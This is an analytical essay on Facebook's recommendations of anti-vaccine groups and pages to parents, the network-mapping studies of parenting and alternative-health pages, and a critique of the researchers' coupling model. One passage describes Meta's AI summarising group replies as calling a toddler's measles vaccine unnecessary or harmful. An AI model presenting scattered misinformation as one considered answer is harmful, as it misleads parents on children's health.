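Facebook first restricted suggestions of anti-vaccine groups in March 2019. Facebook's *Combatting Vaccine Misinformation* (2019) gave the example of excluding a whole group or page from recommendations if its administrator posted a vaccine hoax that leading health organisations had identified. That version of the rule might not have applied if the administrator let members post the hoaxes instead.

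Facebook went much further in September 2020, when it announced that it was starting to remove all health groups from its recommendations, whether or not they spread misinformation. In *Our Latest Steps to Keep Facebook Groups Safe*, Alison (2020), then a Facebook vice president of engineering, wrote that people should get health information from authoritative sources. Users could still search for health groups or invite friends to them.

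The Markup then tested Facebook's promise in *Facebook Said It Would Stop Recommending Anti-Vaccine Groups. It Didn’t* (2021). Between November 2020 and May 2021, 3,156 people across the United States shared their Facebook data, including the groups the site recommended to them. Facebook had suggested groups with names containing words such as "health", "COVID" or "vaccine" to 1,159 of them, or 37%. Reporters read the posts and descriptions of the most suspicious results. They identified 16 groups and pages full of vaccine misinformation and another 15 that encouraged people to ignore advice on masks.

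The 37% overstates how often Facebook broke its promise, because many of the groups were about fitness or healthy living. The count of 31 is probably too low, since the search relied on group names and anti-vaccine groups often avoid obvious words. The activist Erin Elizabeth and other anti-vaccine group administrators wrote "V" instead of "vaccine". One of her groups, Health Freedom Group, gained more than 73,000 members in under a year, and Facebook was still recommending it in December 2020.

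One of the suggested pages, "Southern California Proud Parents of Unvaccinated Children", had not posted since April 2015. Unlike a preference for active communities, an overlap in followers with other pages could explain the suggestion, because a page keeps its followers after it stops posting.

Facebook's spokesperson said the software removed groups that posted "a significant amount of health or medical advice" from recommendations, while groups about fitness, wellness or personal development could stay. This rule was much narrower than the one Alison had announced, and it leaves a large gap in parenting, where a group about natural remedies for teething can easily pass as a wellness group. Naomi Smith, an Australian sociologist who studies vaccine misinformation, told The Markup that Facebook would "probably leave you alone" if you made a page about natural health.

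The same thing had happened with political groups. In January 2021, The Markup reported that 12 of the 100 groups Facebook recommended most to The Markup's panel were political, although Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that Facebook had stopped recommending such groups.

Facebook's general recommendation guidelines ruled out exaggerated health claims when Facebook first published them, according to Social Media Today, but it is unclear whether that rule still applies. Meta's account of what it recommends, updated in April 2025, still covers "Groups you should join" and refers to the guidelines, but does not mention health groups. A parent therefore can't assume that Facebook checks a group's health advice before suggesting it.

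### An outside test of vaccine pages

The 2020 promise covered groups but not pages. Avaaz, an organisation that campaigns against misinformation, tested page suggestions with two new Facebook accounts. Over two days, the suggestions led the accounts to 109 pages with anti-vaccine content and a combined 1.4 million followers. Avaaz asked why Facebook had not also examined its page recommendations after recognising that group recommendations could spread vaccine falsehoods. It pointed out that Facebook already detected posts about Covid vaccines to put warning labels on them, and could have used the same detection to decide which pages to examine more closely.

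The test shows how easily a new account could reach this material, but the 109 pages would be most of what Facebook suggested if the total was 150, and only about 5% if it was 2,000. Two accounts are also too few to rule out chance.

A stronger audit would compare matched accounts. Researchers could create 50 pairs of new accounts for fictional mothers, matching each pair on age, town and interests, then have one account in each pair join a natural-birth group and the other a baby sleep group. People who didn't know which group each account had joined would label the first 100 suggestions it received over the following week. If the natural-birth accounts got an average of eight anti-vaccine suggestions and the baby sleep accounts got one, joining the natural-birth group would explain the difference. The Markup's panel could not isolate a cause, but it recorded what Facebook suggested to people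 with friends and years of history, which new accounts lack.

### Crunchy Moms

The most recent case is a Facebook group for "crunchy" mothers, slang for those who prefer natural products and remedies. Michelle R. Smith published an investigation of it in the Guardian on 6 November 2026. *Meta, Misinformation and Children's Health* (H G, 2026) gives the group's full name as "Crunchy Moms: Natural Living & Clean Products" and its size as nearly half a million members. The group started in March 2025, less than three months after Meta ended fact-checking in the United States, according to a newsletter quoted by Sommer (2026). Its membership therefore grew by about 25,000 a month on average, roughly four times as fast as Health Freedom Group's.

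According to the newsletter's summary of the investigation, group members regularly made false claims, including that vaccines cause autism and sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), that measles is harmless, and that black salve, a caustic paste, can treat skin cancer. A parent in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, asked whether to vaccinate a toddler. Two babies in the county had died of measles that year, but members replied that children "cannot die of measles".

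Meta's AI then summarised the replies as calling the vaccine "unnecessary or even harmful". This may well have been a fair summary, but the parent had asked a medical question in a group where opponents of vaccination were keen to answer, and a summary makes their separate opinions look like one considered answer. It also comes from Meta rather than from a stranger whose other posts the parent could check.

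Meta's rules prohibit most of this misinformation. Its current policy, *Misinformation*, lists claims that vaccines cause autism or SIDS among those Meta removes, and names black salve as an example of a harmful miracle cure. The policy also covers the claim that measles cannot kill, but moderators need more information or context before acting on it.

The Guardian reported more than 50 posts to Facebook as violations. It never received a response, and nearly all of the posts stayed online. This is strong evidence that reporting did not work in this group, but it does not show what share of false posts Meta removes, because the sample excluded any posts Facebook had already taken down.

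The investigation also criticised Facebook for placing the group's posts in the feeds of parents who had never joined. DiResta, now a professor at Georgetown University, said that "Meta is pushing this thing unsolicited into the feeds of particularly new parents". The 2020 promise might not have prevented this even if it still applied, because the group's name presents it as being about natural living, and Alison's announcement covered suggestions of groups to join, not individual posts from them.

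Journalists can show that Facebook put these posts in front of particular parents who hadn't asked for them, but without exposure figures for new parents and for other people, they can't tell how many parents saw the posts or whether new parents saw them more often. The group's growth doesn't show this either, because half a million people could have joined through suggested posts, friends' invitations, searches or promotion on other sites, and outsiders can't tell which from the total.

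Meta could probably find out how many members of Crunchy Moms joined through its suggestions. Its 2016 presentation traced joins to particular recommendation features, so the company had records of how people reached a group. To learn how many would have joined anyway, Meta would have to stop suggesting the group and its posts to a random sample of parents, then compare the share of them who joined with the share among everyone else.

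## How parenting pages on Facebook became connected to anti-vaccine and conspiracy pages

Only Meta can trace how parents arrive at a group like Crunchy Moms, but outsiders could study the third route, the links between communities. A George Washington University team led by the physicist Neil Johnson mapped the links between Facebook pages. Through these links, one page's posts can reach another page's followers.

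The team's first map, published in *The online competition between pro- and anti-vaccination views* (2020), covered pages with nearly 100 million combined followers as they stood in 2019, shortly before the pandemic. Pro-vaccine pages had more followers in total, but there were more anti-vaccine pages, and they had more links with pages that took neither side, as Discover's *Anti-Vaxxers’ Social Networks are Ripe With People Susceptible to Their Misinformation* explained. Anti-vaccine pages were in the middle of the map among the neutral ones, while most pro-vaccine pages were far away.

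*How Social Media Machinery Pulled Mainstream Parenting Communities Closer to Extremes* (Restrepo, Illari and colleagues, 2021) extended the map to the end of 2020 and sorted the neutral pages by subject. The university's 2022 announcement was based on this study.

### How the researchers built the map

Restrepo and colleagues built a starting list of pages by searching Facebook for vaccine-related words. They added the pages that those pages liked and removed businesses and anything else that was not a community of users. At least two people then independently read and classified each page. When they disagreed, a third person read the page and all three discussed it until they agreed. This happened in about 15% of cases, according to Illari, Restrepo and Johnson (2025), in *Long-term resilience of online battle over vaccines and beyond*, who followed the same pages until 2025.

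The finished map had 1,356 pages and 7,154 links.

| Class | Pages | Followers | Average followers per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-vaccine | 211 | 13.0 million | 62,000 |
| Anti-vaccine | 501 | 7.5 million | 15,000 |
| Neutral | 644 | 66.2 million | 103,000 |

A page counted as pro-vaccine or anti-vaccine if its title or description said so, or if at least 2 of its 25 latest posts took that side. All other pages counted as neutral, including those that promoted conspiracy theories about fluoride or chemtrails (chemicals that aircraft supposedly spray on people) but took no stance on vaccines. Some of the 66.2 million followers of neutral pages were therefore following conspiracy pages. A parenting page with 2 anti-vaccine posts and 23 about sleep and recipes would have counted as anti-vaccine, so the parenting pages on the map had at most 1 anti-vaccine post among their latest 25.

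The follower totals probably count some people more than once. The researchers added up the likes of every page, and Illari and colleagues justify this by saying that users like only one page on average. People who follow arguments about vaccines may like more. Schmidt, Zollo and colleagues (2018) found in *Polarization of the Vaccination Debate on Facebook* that people active on anti-vaccine pages interacted with an average of 2.45 of them. If the same were true of this map, the 7.5 million followers of anti-vaccine pages would be about 3 million people.

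Only 64 of the 1,356 pages were mainstream parenting pages. An early version of the study by Johnson, Velásquez and colleagues (2021), *Mainstreaming of conspiracy theories and misinformation*, lists their subjects, which ranged from breastfeeding and discipline to home birth, homeschooling and parental rights. The pages had 57,895 followers on average, with a range from 25 to more than 1.3 million. The label "mainstream" doesn't quite fit some of them, because parents who want to give birth and teach their children at home may already be wary of official institutions.

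The researchers included neutral pages on the map only if those pages already had links with pro-vaccine or anti-vaccine pages before the pandemic. The 64 parenting pages in the study were therefore already close to the argument over vaccines, and we can't use the study to estimate how common such pages were on Facebook.

### The route through alternative health

The researchers drew the map with ForceAtlas2, a program that makes all pages repel one another, while links, which show that one page likes another, pull pages together like springs. The program moves the pages until these forces balance, so pages with many links between them end up close together. It has no information about what the pages discuss, so parenting pages form a cluster because they like one another's pages.

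Two clusters of conspiracy pages lay near the parenting cluster, in a part of the map with about 30 million followers. These pages covered subjects such as climate change, but not Covid or vaccines. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2020, the distance from the parenting cluster to the conspiracy clusters shrank by about 22% on average. The angle between the lines from the parenting cluster to the two conspiracy clusters narrowed from 39 to 31 degrees.

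No parenting page had a link with a conspiracy page. The early version of the study had reported "very few" such links. Alternative-health pages, which covered homeopathy, naturopathy, spiritual healing and similar practices, had links with both groups and so connected them indirectly.

Suppose the mother in the earlier example follows a baby-food page that likes a page about herbal remedies, which in turn likes a page about fluoride in tap water. A post from the fluoride page has to get through twice to reach her. If one post in 20 gets through at each step, she could see one in 400 of the fluoride page's posts. Alternative-health pages can also make such claims themselves, and those posts have to get through only once to reach her.

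Restrepo and colleagues found conspiracy theories on the alternative-health pages, mostly deep in the replies to comments rather than in the posts. One text there combined World War III, 5G, vaccines, oil rigs and vitamins. This complicates the idea that page links carried the material to parents, because a link passes on a page's posts but not the comments beneath them. A parent would have had to open the comments, or someone would have had to copy the claim into a new post.

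Johnson and colleagues suggest that alternative-health pages made conspiracy theories more palatable, often unintentionally, by telling parents that they had the power to build up a child's immune system. This seems plausible and fits the crunchy mothers who had joined a group about natural living. To check this, Restrepo and colleagues counted positive and negative words on 60 websites outside Facebook. An alternative-health site had the most positive language, but that is weak evidence that it passes conspiracy theories to parents.

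### Better connected without new links

Johnson and colleagues also calculated betweenness centrality, which measures how often a page lies on the shortest paths between other pages. The scores of some alternative-health pages rose by as much as 40% during 2020. The researchers attribute this to a rearrangement of links rather than an increase in the number of links.

A small example shows how a page can become more central without gaining a link. Suppose that three parenting pages all have links with one another, and so do three conspiracy pages. Two alternative-health pages, A and B, each have links with all six. There are nine ways to pair a parenting page with a conspiracy page, and the shortest path between them can go through either A or B. Each therefore gets half the credit for every pair:

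betweenness of A = 9 × ½ = 4.5

If Facebook deletes B, every path has to go through A, and A's score doubles to 9 even though conspiracy theories have fewer ways to reach parents. A 40% increase in a page's score could mean that the page became a more important connection, that other connections disappeared, or both.

At the end of 2020, Restrepo and colleagues counted only 13 links between the 64 parenting pages and all the alternative-health pages. A single page manager who had liked five alternative-health pages would account for more than a third of those links.

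### How much a distance on the map means

Restrepo and colleagues warn that their distances and angles are "just rough estimates" and caution against reading too much into network layouts. But they argue, with supporting calculations, that changes in a layout still reflect changes in the links. This is a reasonable defence of using the layout to detect a change, but it doesn't show what changed.

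One possibility is that this whole part of the map contracted. If the two conspiracy clusters were equally far from the parenting cluster, and both distances shrank by 22%, the new gap between the conspiracy clusters as a fraction of the old one would be:

0.78 × sin(15.5°) ÷ sin(19.5°) ≈ 0.62

By this calculation, the distance between the conspiracy clusters shrank by about 38%, faster than their distance from the parents did. Conspiracy communities may mainly have been consolidating, in which case the paper's title would be a little misleading in describing parents as "pulled" towards extremes. The distance between two clusters also doesn't show which of them moved.

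Two dates are also too few to establish that the pandemic caused the change. If the distance had also shrunk by 20% in 2019, the change in 2020 would look ordinary. Taking the same measurement for neutral pages on another subject, such as pets, would help show whether anything unusual was happening to parents.

Counting links would be easier to interpret than measuring a drawing. There were no direct links between the two kinds of page, so a parenting page was always at least two links away from a conspiracy page. If, for example, the number of parenting pages two links away had risen from 10 of 64 at the end of 2019 to 30 a year later, that would be a clear sign that parenting pages had become more exposed.

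### The anti-vaccine pages nearby

Parenting pages needed no intermediary to connect them to anti-vaccine pages. Restrepo and colleagues counted these links for the 64 parenting pages, and used them in a mathematical model of parents' concern about official health guidance:

| Linked with | Number of links |
|---|---|
| Other parenting pages | 80 |
| Anti-vaccine pages | 75 |
| Pro-vaccine pages | 19 |
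| Alternative-health pages | 13 |

Of parenting pages' 94 links with pages that took a side on vaccines, 80% were with anti-vaccine pages. As with amplification, the size of the effect depends on the baseline. Anti-vaccine pages made up 70% of the pages that took a side, so parenting pages would have had nearly as high a share of anti-vaccine links if they had picked pages at random. But anti-vaccine pages had only 37% of the followers of pages that took a side, so the effect looks much larger if bigger pages should be expected to attract more links.

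The anti-vaccine pages were also well connected to one another. The five pages with the highest betweenness centrality on the map were all anti-vaccine. Each had more than 100 links, and they lay close to the parenting cluster. None was especially large, and they ranked 54th, 72nd, 64th, 473rd and 248th by number of followers.

Restrepo and colleagues argue that this core could continually supply parenting pages with misinformation about Covid and vaccines, and that being fairly small helped its pages escape Facebook's moderators. A list of the biggest anti-vaccine pages would have missed them. Several of the pages also had administrators in different countries, who could adapt a claim to local concerns, and some told their followers to regroup on platforms such as Telegram and Gab.

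The direction of the links complicates the idea that misinformation spread outward from a core of pages. The table shows, for each of the five pages, the number of pages that liked it minus the number it liked.

| Rank by betweenness | Pages that liked it, minus pages it liked |
|---|---|
| 1 | +139 |
| 2 | −107 |
| 3 | +67 |
| 4 | −121 |
| 5 | −118 |

A page's posts travel to the pages that like it. Two of these pages were therefore well placed to spread material, while the other three were better placed to collect it. Restrepo and colleagues compare the two kinds of page to a lock and key, because a page that collects a lot can work well with one that is widely followed. But the pages would still have to share material with each other, and a count of links doesn't show how often they did.

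Chance does not explain the imbalances. The five values were between 28 and 59 standard deviations from those expected when the researchers randomised the links in the network. The people running these pages evidently had different aims, and some were very keen to follow other pages.

### Who could reach parents in early 2020

*Losing the battle over best-science guidance early in a crisis* (2021), by the same team, examined where parents' Covid guidance could have come from. It used posts from January to August 2020 and the links between pages through which those posts could spread. It estimated that 1.10 million people in parenting communities were exposed to Covid guidance only from sources that were not pro-vaccine, compared with 503 who were exposed to it only from pro-vaccine sources.

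That is a ratio of about 2,200 to 1. Across all neutral pages, the corresponding figures were 7.19 million and 1.28 million, or about 6 to 1. Another 5.40 million people were exposed to both kinds of source.

The 503 followers can't represent many parenting pages, and may all belong to a single tiny one. If one more parenting page of average size had received guidance only from pro-vaccine sources, the 503 would have become about 58,400 and the ratio would have fallen to 19 to 1. The 1.10 million figure is nearly as sensitive. It must leave out the largest parenting page, which alone had more than 1.3 million followers, so one different link could have more than doubled the total. Such changes would greatly alter the ratio, but the finding that parents mostly lacked pro-vaccine sources could still hold.

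"Not pro-vaccine" also covers a lot of harmless advice, such as a parenting page's reminder to wash hands or a pet page's explanation of how to visit the vet during a lockdown. The figure is evidence that medical sources were missing, but it doesn't show that 1.10 million parents were exposed to misinformation.

The researchers also did not know how many of these parents saw any of the posts. They measured a page's audience by the number of people who liked it, so the 1.10 million and the 503 are best understood as the numbers of people such guidance could have reached.

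In January 2020, parenting communities were already becoming intertwined with communities that resisted expert advice, according to Columbian College of Arts and Sciences' *Study: Online Battle Lost Early in COVID Crisis* (2022). By mid-February, before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, parenting communities had started to share their own Covid guidance with one another. Official health and science communities were active on Facebook throughout this period but mostly talked among themselves.

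Johnson called this "a huge missed opportunity" and suggested that health experts concentrate on mainstream communities instead of extreme ones. The dates partly support him, because parents were already discussing the subject with others before a campaign starting in March could have reached them. They don't show that an earlier campaign would have worked, and in January health authorities were still trying to understand the virus.

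The researchers also compared their map with 1,000 shuffled networks. This matters because chance alone could produce a very uneven result. Only 16% of the pages on the map were pro-vaccine. If a parenting page liked three pages at random, there would be a 60% chance that none was pro-vaccine and a 0.4% chance that all three were:

(1,145 ÷ 1,356)³ ≈ 0.60 and (211 ÷ 1,356)³ ≈ 0.004

Random liking would therefore make the first outcome about 160 times as common as the second. Researchers can use shuffled networks to distinguish such chance differences from a real tendency of some communities to listen to others, but not to explain that tendency. Parents might have sought out alternative views, or pro-vaccine pages might have made little effort to appeal to parents.

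The researchers also tested the effect of misclassifying 15% of the pages, about the rate at which the people classifying them had at first disagreed.

### Page managers made the links

These studies examined links that people chose, so none of them measured a recommendation algorithm. The "social media machinery" in the parenting study's title refers to the combination of Facebook's community features, its business model and its users' behaviour.

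An algorithm could still have been involved. Facebook might have suggested the alternative-health page to the person running the baby-food page, and its feed ranking would later have affected which of that page's posts parents saw. The maps contain no information about either, so the researchers could not tell how many of the 7,154 links would have disappeared if Facebook had switched off its page suggestions in 2019.

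Illari and colleagues take a link from one page to another as a sign of interest in that page's content, not necessarily approval, since managers sometimes follow pages they disagree with. A parenting page's manager might follow an anti-vaccine page to see which rumours are about to reach their own members.

There is some evidence that links between pages matter. Johnson and colleagues report that linked pages tend to be active at the same times, and they put the average correlation in activity at 0.255 for linked pages and 0.115 for unlinked ones. But neither correlation is high, and people running pages on similar topics would respond to the same news even if their pages had never liked each other. Better evidence would come from following parenting pages before and after their managers added a link to an alternative-health page, and checking whether similar pages without a new link changed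 in the same way.

### What the followers did

Schmidt and colleagues had studied Facebook's vaccine pages by looking at users instead of managers. They collected the likes and comments of 2.6 million people on 145 pro-vaccine and 98 anti-vaccine pages from January 2010 to May 2017. For each user, they calculated:

polarisation = (likes on one side − likes on the other) ÷ total likes

Someone who liked nine anti-vaccine posts and one pro-vaccine post would score 0.8 in the anti-vaccine direction. Most people who gave at least ten likes scored exactly 1 in one direction or the other, meaning they had liked posts from only one side.

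This doesn't contradict the George Washington University maps, because Schmidt and colleagues included only pages with vaccine-related words in their names or descriptions, which would have excluded most parenting pages. So we can't tell from the study whether a mother who followed a parenting page also liked anti-vaccine posts. Researchers could use the same method to find out, by counting the people who had liked posts on both a parenting page and an anti-vaccine page and checking whether that number rose after the pages became linked.

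The two approaches gave similar results for anti-vaccine pages. Schmidt and colleagues found that these pages shared many users and that new pages quickly joined the existing cluster, which supports the idea of a close-knit core. The results differed for pro-vaccine pages, most of which had many links with one another in Restrepo and colleagues' study, while Schmidt and colleagues found that different people liked different pages. The studies covered different pages and years, but the contrast suggests that pages can be closely linked even when they share few followers.

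### Private groups and other gaps

The maps also leave out groups, including private ones like those in *Expectant and New Mothers' Use of Facebook Private Groups*. Restrepo and colleagues say that many of the pages they studied act as a public front for private groups and post links to them. They think the network of pages is probably a "crude skeletal structure" for the hidden network of groups. That may be true for groups that grew out of pages, but a local mothers' group with 20,000 members may have no page, and members can bring in anti-vaccine posts without a page link.

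Other researchers have made similar maps by finding pages with CrowdTangle, a search tool owned by Facebook, or by treating two pages as linked when one posted the other's web address. Restrepo and colleagues object that outsiders couldn't check how CrowdTangle chose its results, and that a web address in a post doesn't prove a meaningful connection between two communities. Their own links, based on one page liking another, are more clearly defined. But a manager can like a page once and forget about it, while someone who posts a web address has at least drawn readers' attention to it on a particular day.

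Restrepo and colleagues tested their main conclusions by randomising or removing up to 10% of the pages, links and categories, and the conclusions held. This is good protection against scattered mistakes, such as a misread page or a link the software missed, but it protects less against systematic gaps. The test can't show how the map would look if it included parenting pages with no connection to the vaccine debate, or private groups. The map records links between pages, so half a million parents could join a group like Crunchy Moms without changing it.

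## A mathematical model of parents' distrust of health guidance

The maps show where parenting pages stood on only two dates, so Restrepo and colleagues built a small mathematical model to forecast how concerned parents would become about official health guidance and to find out what might calm them.

The researchers treated all 64 mainstream parenting pages as a single unit and called its level of concern G. They didn't survey parents, but took high activity as a sign of high concern, reasoning that parents who had no concerns about official guidance would hardly take part in the debate over it. This is a big assumption, because a page that reminds its followers when the next vaccine is due adds as much to G as one that accuses doctors of hiding something.

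### Building the equation

The team had previously studied how jihadist and far-right communities grow online, and found that a simple equation described this fairly well:

dx/dt = a(x₀ − x)

Here x is the size of a community, dx/dt is how fast it is growing, x₀ is the largest size it can reach, and a determines how quickly it approaches that size. If x₀ is 100 and a is 0.1 per week, a community of 20 people gains members at a rate of 8 a week, and a community of 90 gains only 1 a week.

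For parents, Restrepo and colleagues replaced the fixed maximum with the activity of the pages around them:

dG/dt = g_R(R* − G) + g_B(B* − G) + g_G(G₀ − G)

R* is the level of anti-vaccine activity, B* is the level of pro-vaccine activity, and G₀ is the average level among neutral pages. Each coupling g measures how strongly one type of page influences parents. A positive coupling pulls parents' concern towards that type's level, and a negative coupling pushes it away. For example, if anti-vaccine activity is 3, parents' concern is 1 and g_R is 0.5, anti-vaccine pages add 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1 to the rate at which concern rises.

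The researchers read the pages and judged that parents' concern rose with activity on anti-vaccine pages and on other neutral pages, and fell with activity on pro-vaccine pages. They therefore made g_R and g_G positive and g_B negative.

R* and B* are constants because the researchers assumed that both sides had reached a steady level of activity by the time vaccines were available. In the fuller version of the model, each side has its own equation. Anti-vaccine pages respond to pro-vaccine pages by turning official guidance into their own versions of it, while pro-vaccine pages don't respond to anyone. With the values the researchers chose, the anti-vaccine response cancels about a sixth of the calming effect of any extra pro-vaccine activity.

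### Solving it

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that contain G gives:

dG/dt = (g_R R* + g_B B* + g_G G₀) − sG, where s = g_R + g_B + g_G

Concern stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. This happens at the resting level, G*:

G* = (g_R R* + g_B B* + g_G G₀) ÷ s

The equation then shortens to dG/dt = s(G* − G), which has an exact solution:

G(t) = G* − [G* − G(0)] e^(−st)

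The part in square brackets is the gap between the resting level and parents' starting concern. If s is positive, the gap shrinks over time and concern settles at G*. If s is negative, concern keeps moving further from G*. Restrepo and colleagues call s = 0 a tipping point, a value at which a small change in conditions switches a system from one long-run behaviour to another.

They estimated that s was positive. They judged from news reports and online comments that parents' concern was still below its resting level, so they predicted it would rise and become "endemic", settling permanently at a potentially high level. This forecast is hard to check because they left how best to measure G to a later study.

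They also concluded that only the sum of the couplings matters for the future of G, wherever the individual couplings come from. Only the sum affects how quickly concern approaches its resting level, but the level itself also depends on the individual couplings. Suppose that anti-vaccine activity is 3 and pro-vaccine and neutral activity are both 1. Couplings of 0.5, −1 and 1 (for anti-vaccine, pro-vaccine and neutral pages) give a resting level of 3. Couplings of 1, −1 and 0.5 have the same sum but give a resting level of 5.

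### Two estimates of the coupling sum

Restrepo and colleagues first estimated s by adjusting the model until its curves looked like two sets of Facebook data from 2020. One set was the number of pages that featured Covid guidance and had another page linking to them, and the other was the number of pages that linked to those pages. Couplings of 0.5 for anti-vaccine pages and 1 for neutral pages fit both sets. The pro-vaccine coupling was −1 for one set and −1.1 for the other, so s was 0.5 or 0.4, which they reported as 0.45 ± 0.05.

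The ± 0.05 is half the difference between these two values, not a statistical margin of error, and the researchers say they were not looking for a rigorous best fit. The estimate describes all 644 neutral pages, including those about pets and organic food, rather than parenting pages in particular.

The other estimate used the parenting pages' links. The researchers counted 75 links with anti-vaccine pages and 13 with alternative-health pages as raising concern, and 19 with pro-vaccine pages as lowering it. They assumed that half of the 80 links among parenting pages raised concern and half lowered it:

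s = (75 − 19 + 13 + 40 − 40) ÷ 187 = 69/187 ≈ 0.37

They gave no evidence for the even split, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table compares their estimate with new calculations that treat the 80 links differently.

| Treatment of the 80 links among parenting pages | Estimate of s |
|---|---|
| All raise concern | 149/187 ≈ 0.80 |
| Half raise it and half lower it (the published estimate) | 69/187 ≈ 0.37 |
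| All lower concern | −11/187 ≈ −0.06 |
| Left out of the calculation | 69/107 ≈ 0.64 |

The sign of s is more certain than its size, because at least 75 of the 80 links would have to lower concern for s to be negative. But this also assumes that every link with an anti-vaccine page raises concern, including any that a page manager made to monitor rumours.

Restrepo and colleagues found it "pleasing" that two crude, independent methods gave similar values. The agreement means less than it seems to, because the two values measure different things. The value from the curves is a rate, so it depends on the unit of time and would be 12 times as large per year as per month. The value from the links is a fraction of a total and has no unit of time, so the researchers could have made the two agree or disagree just by changing the unit of time.

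### Peer reassurance

The researchers believed that concern would vanish if s were negative, so they looked for a way to make it so. They thought it would be too hard to make anti-vaccine pages less worrying or pro-vaccine pages more reassuring. The remaining option was to change g_G, the coupling with other neutral pages.

They propose "peer reassurance", which means connecting parenting pages with communities that have seen the same material and don't seem concerned, such as pet lovers. Each new link would count as −1 in the link calculation, so Facebook would need to encourage at least 69 new links from the 64 parenting pages, or about 1.1 per page. Strictly, 69 links would only bring the sum to zero, and a 70th would make it negative. The parenting pages had 187 links in the calculation, so adding 69 would be an increase of more than a third.

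In an early version of the study, Johnson and colleagues suggested that Facebook could make such links more prominent. They described the required 82% reduction in total coupling as "modest". In the published model, the total has to fall by more than 100%, because it has to go from positive to negative.

One advantage of peer reassurance is that Facebook would not have to remove posts or decide which claims are false. Restrepo and colleagues think that simply labelling a rumour wrong can increase concern if believers can point to a real source for it. Their example is the rumour that Covid vaccines contain tracking devices, which grew out of a scientific article about a technology for recording vaccinations under the skin. Facebook could also keep the scheme up to date fairly easily, because the pages and the links between them change little from day to day.

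But the researchers tested the remedy only in their equations. A mother who follows a page about baby food may have no interest in posts about dogs. If a dog page never mentions vaccines, she also has no sign that its followers have considered vaccines and feel calm about them.

### Does a negative sum make concern vanish?

The remedy may also fail within the model, because a negative s lowers concern only if concern starts below its resting level, and changing the couplings changes that level.

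The next table shows a calculation with invented values, not a result from the paper. The couplings are 0.5 for anti-vaccine pages, −1 for pro-vaccine pages and −0.1 for neutral pages, so s is −0.6. Pro-vaccine activity and the neutral pages' level are both 1.

| Anti-vaccine activity, R* | Resting level, G* | Starting concern | What happens to concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Falls to zero after about 1.2 units of time |
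| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Grows without limit, reaching 11 after 5 units |
| 3 | −0.67 | 0.5 | Grows without limit, reaching 23 after 5 units |

The first row is the outcome Restrepo and colleagues describe. In the second row, parents start out more worried, and the same couplings make their concern grow forever. In the third, parents start out fairly calm, but anti-vaccine pages are more active. This moves the resting level below zero, so any possible starting concern is above it and can only grow.

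The runaway growth comes from the negative couplings. Pro-vaccine pages lower parents' concern (G) as long as pro-vaccine activity (B*) is higher than G. Once G exceeds B*, (B* − G) is negative, and multiplying it by a negative coupling gives a positive number. Pro-vaccine pages then raise parents' concern, and the effect grows as concern rises. It's hard to see why real parents would respond this way.

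The same thing happens with unconcerned communities, which directly undermines peer reassurance. A negative coupling lowers parents' concern only if the other community is more concerned than parents are. Pet lovers are supposed to be less concerned, so a negative coupling with them raises parents' concern.

We can check this by starting from the couplings that Restrepo and colleagues fitted to the 2020 data (0.5, −1 and 1), setting all three activity levels to 1, and adding a pet community with no concern. These calculations are also new.

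| Coupling between parents and pet pages | s | Parents' concern in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | Settles at 0.33 |
| 0 (no links) | 0.5 | Settles at 1 |
| −0.4 | 0.1 | Settles at 5 |
| −1 | −0.5 | Grows without limit |

A positive coupling with calm pages cuts concern by two thirds without crossing a tipping point. The negative coupling that the researchers recommend raises concern even before s reaches zero. Connecting parents with calmer people can therefore reduce concern in this model, but only if the coupling is positive, and the figure of 69 links then has no basis.

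More charitably, G₀ could stand for the amount of calming material that the pet pages post, as B* does for pro-vaccine pages. A negative coupling would then make sense, but the amount of calming material would have to exceed the parents' level of concern. Most pet pages, however, presumably post almost nothing about vaccines.

The model also gives odd results for actions Facebook might take against anti-vaccine pages. With the fitted couplings and all levels at 1, cutting every link between parents and anti-vaccine pages (g_R = 0) keeps parents' concern at its current level. Keeping the links but silencing the pages (R* = 0) makes concern fade to zero. Parents would see no anti-vaccine posts in either case, so the two actions should have much the same effect. They differ because, in the equation, a link to a silent page reduces parents' concern.

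### Four possible futures

When the resting level is above zero, the equation allows four outcomes:

| | Concern starts below the resting level | Concern starts above the resting level |
|---|---|---|
| s is positive | Rises to the resting level | Falls to the resting level |
| s is negative | Falls to zero | Grows without limit |

Restrepo and colleagues discuss only the left-hand column. But *Losing the battle over best-science guidance early in a crisis*, by several of the same researchers, uses a related model with three equations to illustrate four futures. In one of them, parents' concern escalates while the couplings with neutral and pro-vaccine pages are both negative. Peer reassurance aims for the same combination of signs, since g_B is already negative and the remedy would make g_G negative too. The team had therefore modeled a case in which concern could escalate under the conditions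 it recommends.

Despite these problems, the model is a reasonable way to think about parents whose views drift towards those of the pages around them, and it is simple enough that outsiders can find such problems by checking it by hand. But researchers would need to measure G in the same way over several years, and show that the equation predicts it better than a straight line, before anyone used the model to decide which pages Facebook should connect. Other researchers have simulated individual users and the recommendation system together, which avoids treating 64 different pages as one.

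### The 2020 forecast of anti-vaccine dominance

Before publishing the coupling model, the team made a much more widely reported forecast. *The online competition between pro- and anti-vaccination views*, which appeared in Nature in May 2020, predicted that anti-vaccine views "will dominate in a decade". Axios' *The viral spread of anti-vaccination sentiment* (2020) explained that the prediction came from computer simulations and concerned views on Facebook. It noted that anti-vaccine pages were growing faster than pro-vaccine ones, but that vast majorities of Americans still supported vaccines.

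The decade ends in 2030, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Even then it will be hard to judge, because the result depends on what counts as dominating. On the team's map, anti-vaccine pages already outnumbered pro-vaccine pages but had only 58% as many followers. If the pro-vaccine total stayed the same, anti-vaccine pages would need to gain about 5.7% more followers a year to catch up within ten years, which is not an unusually high rate.

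*The Information Ecosystem of Online Groups with Anti- and Pro-vaccine Views* (2021) identified 2,328 Facebook groups that discussed vaccines between January 2012 and November 2020. Most were anti-vaccine, and they attracted more engagement than the pro-vaccine groups, although this had begun to change towards the end of the period. By number of groups, anti-vaccine views therefore already dominated before the ten years began.

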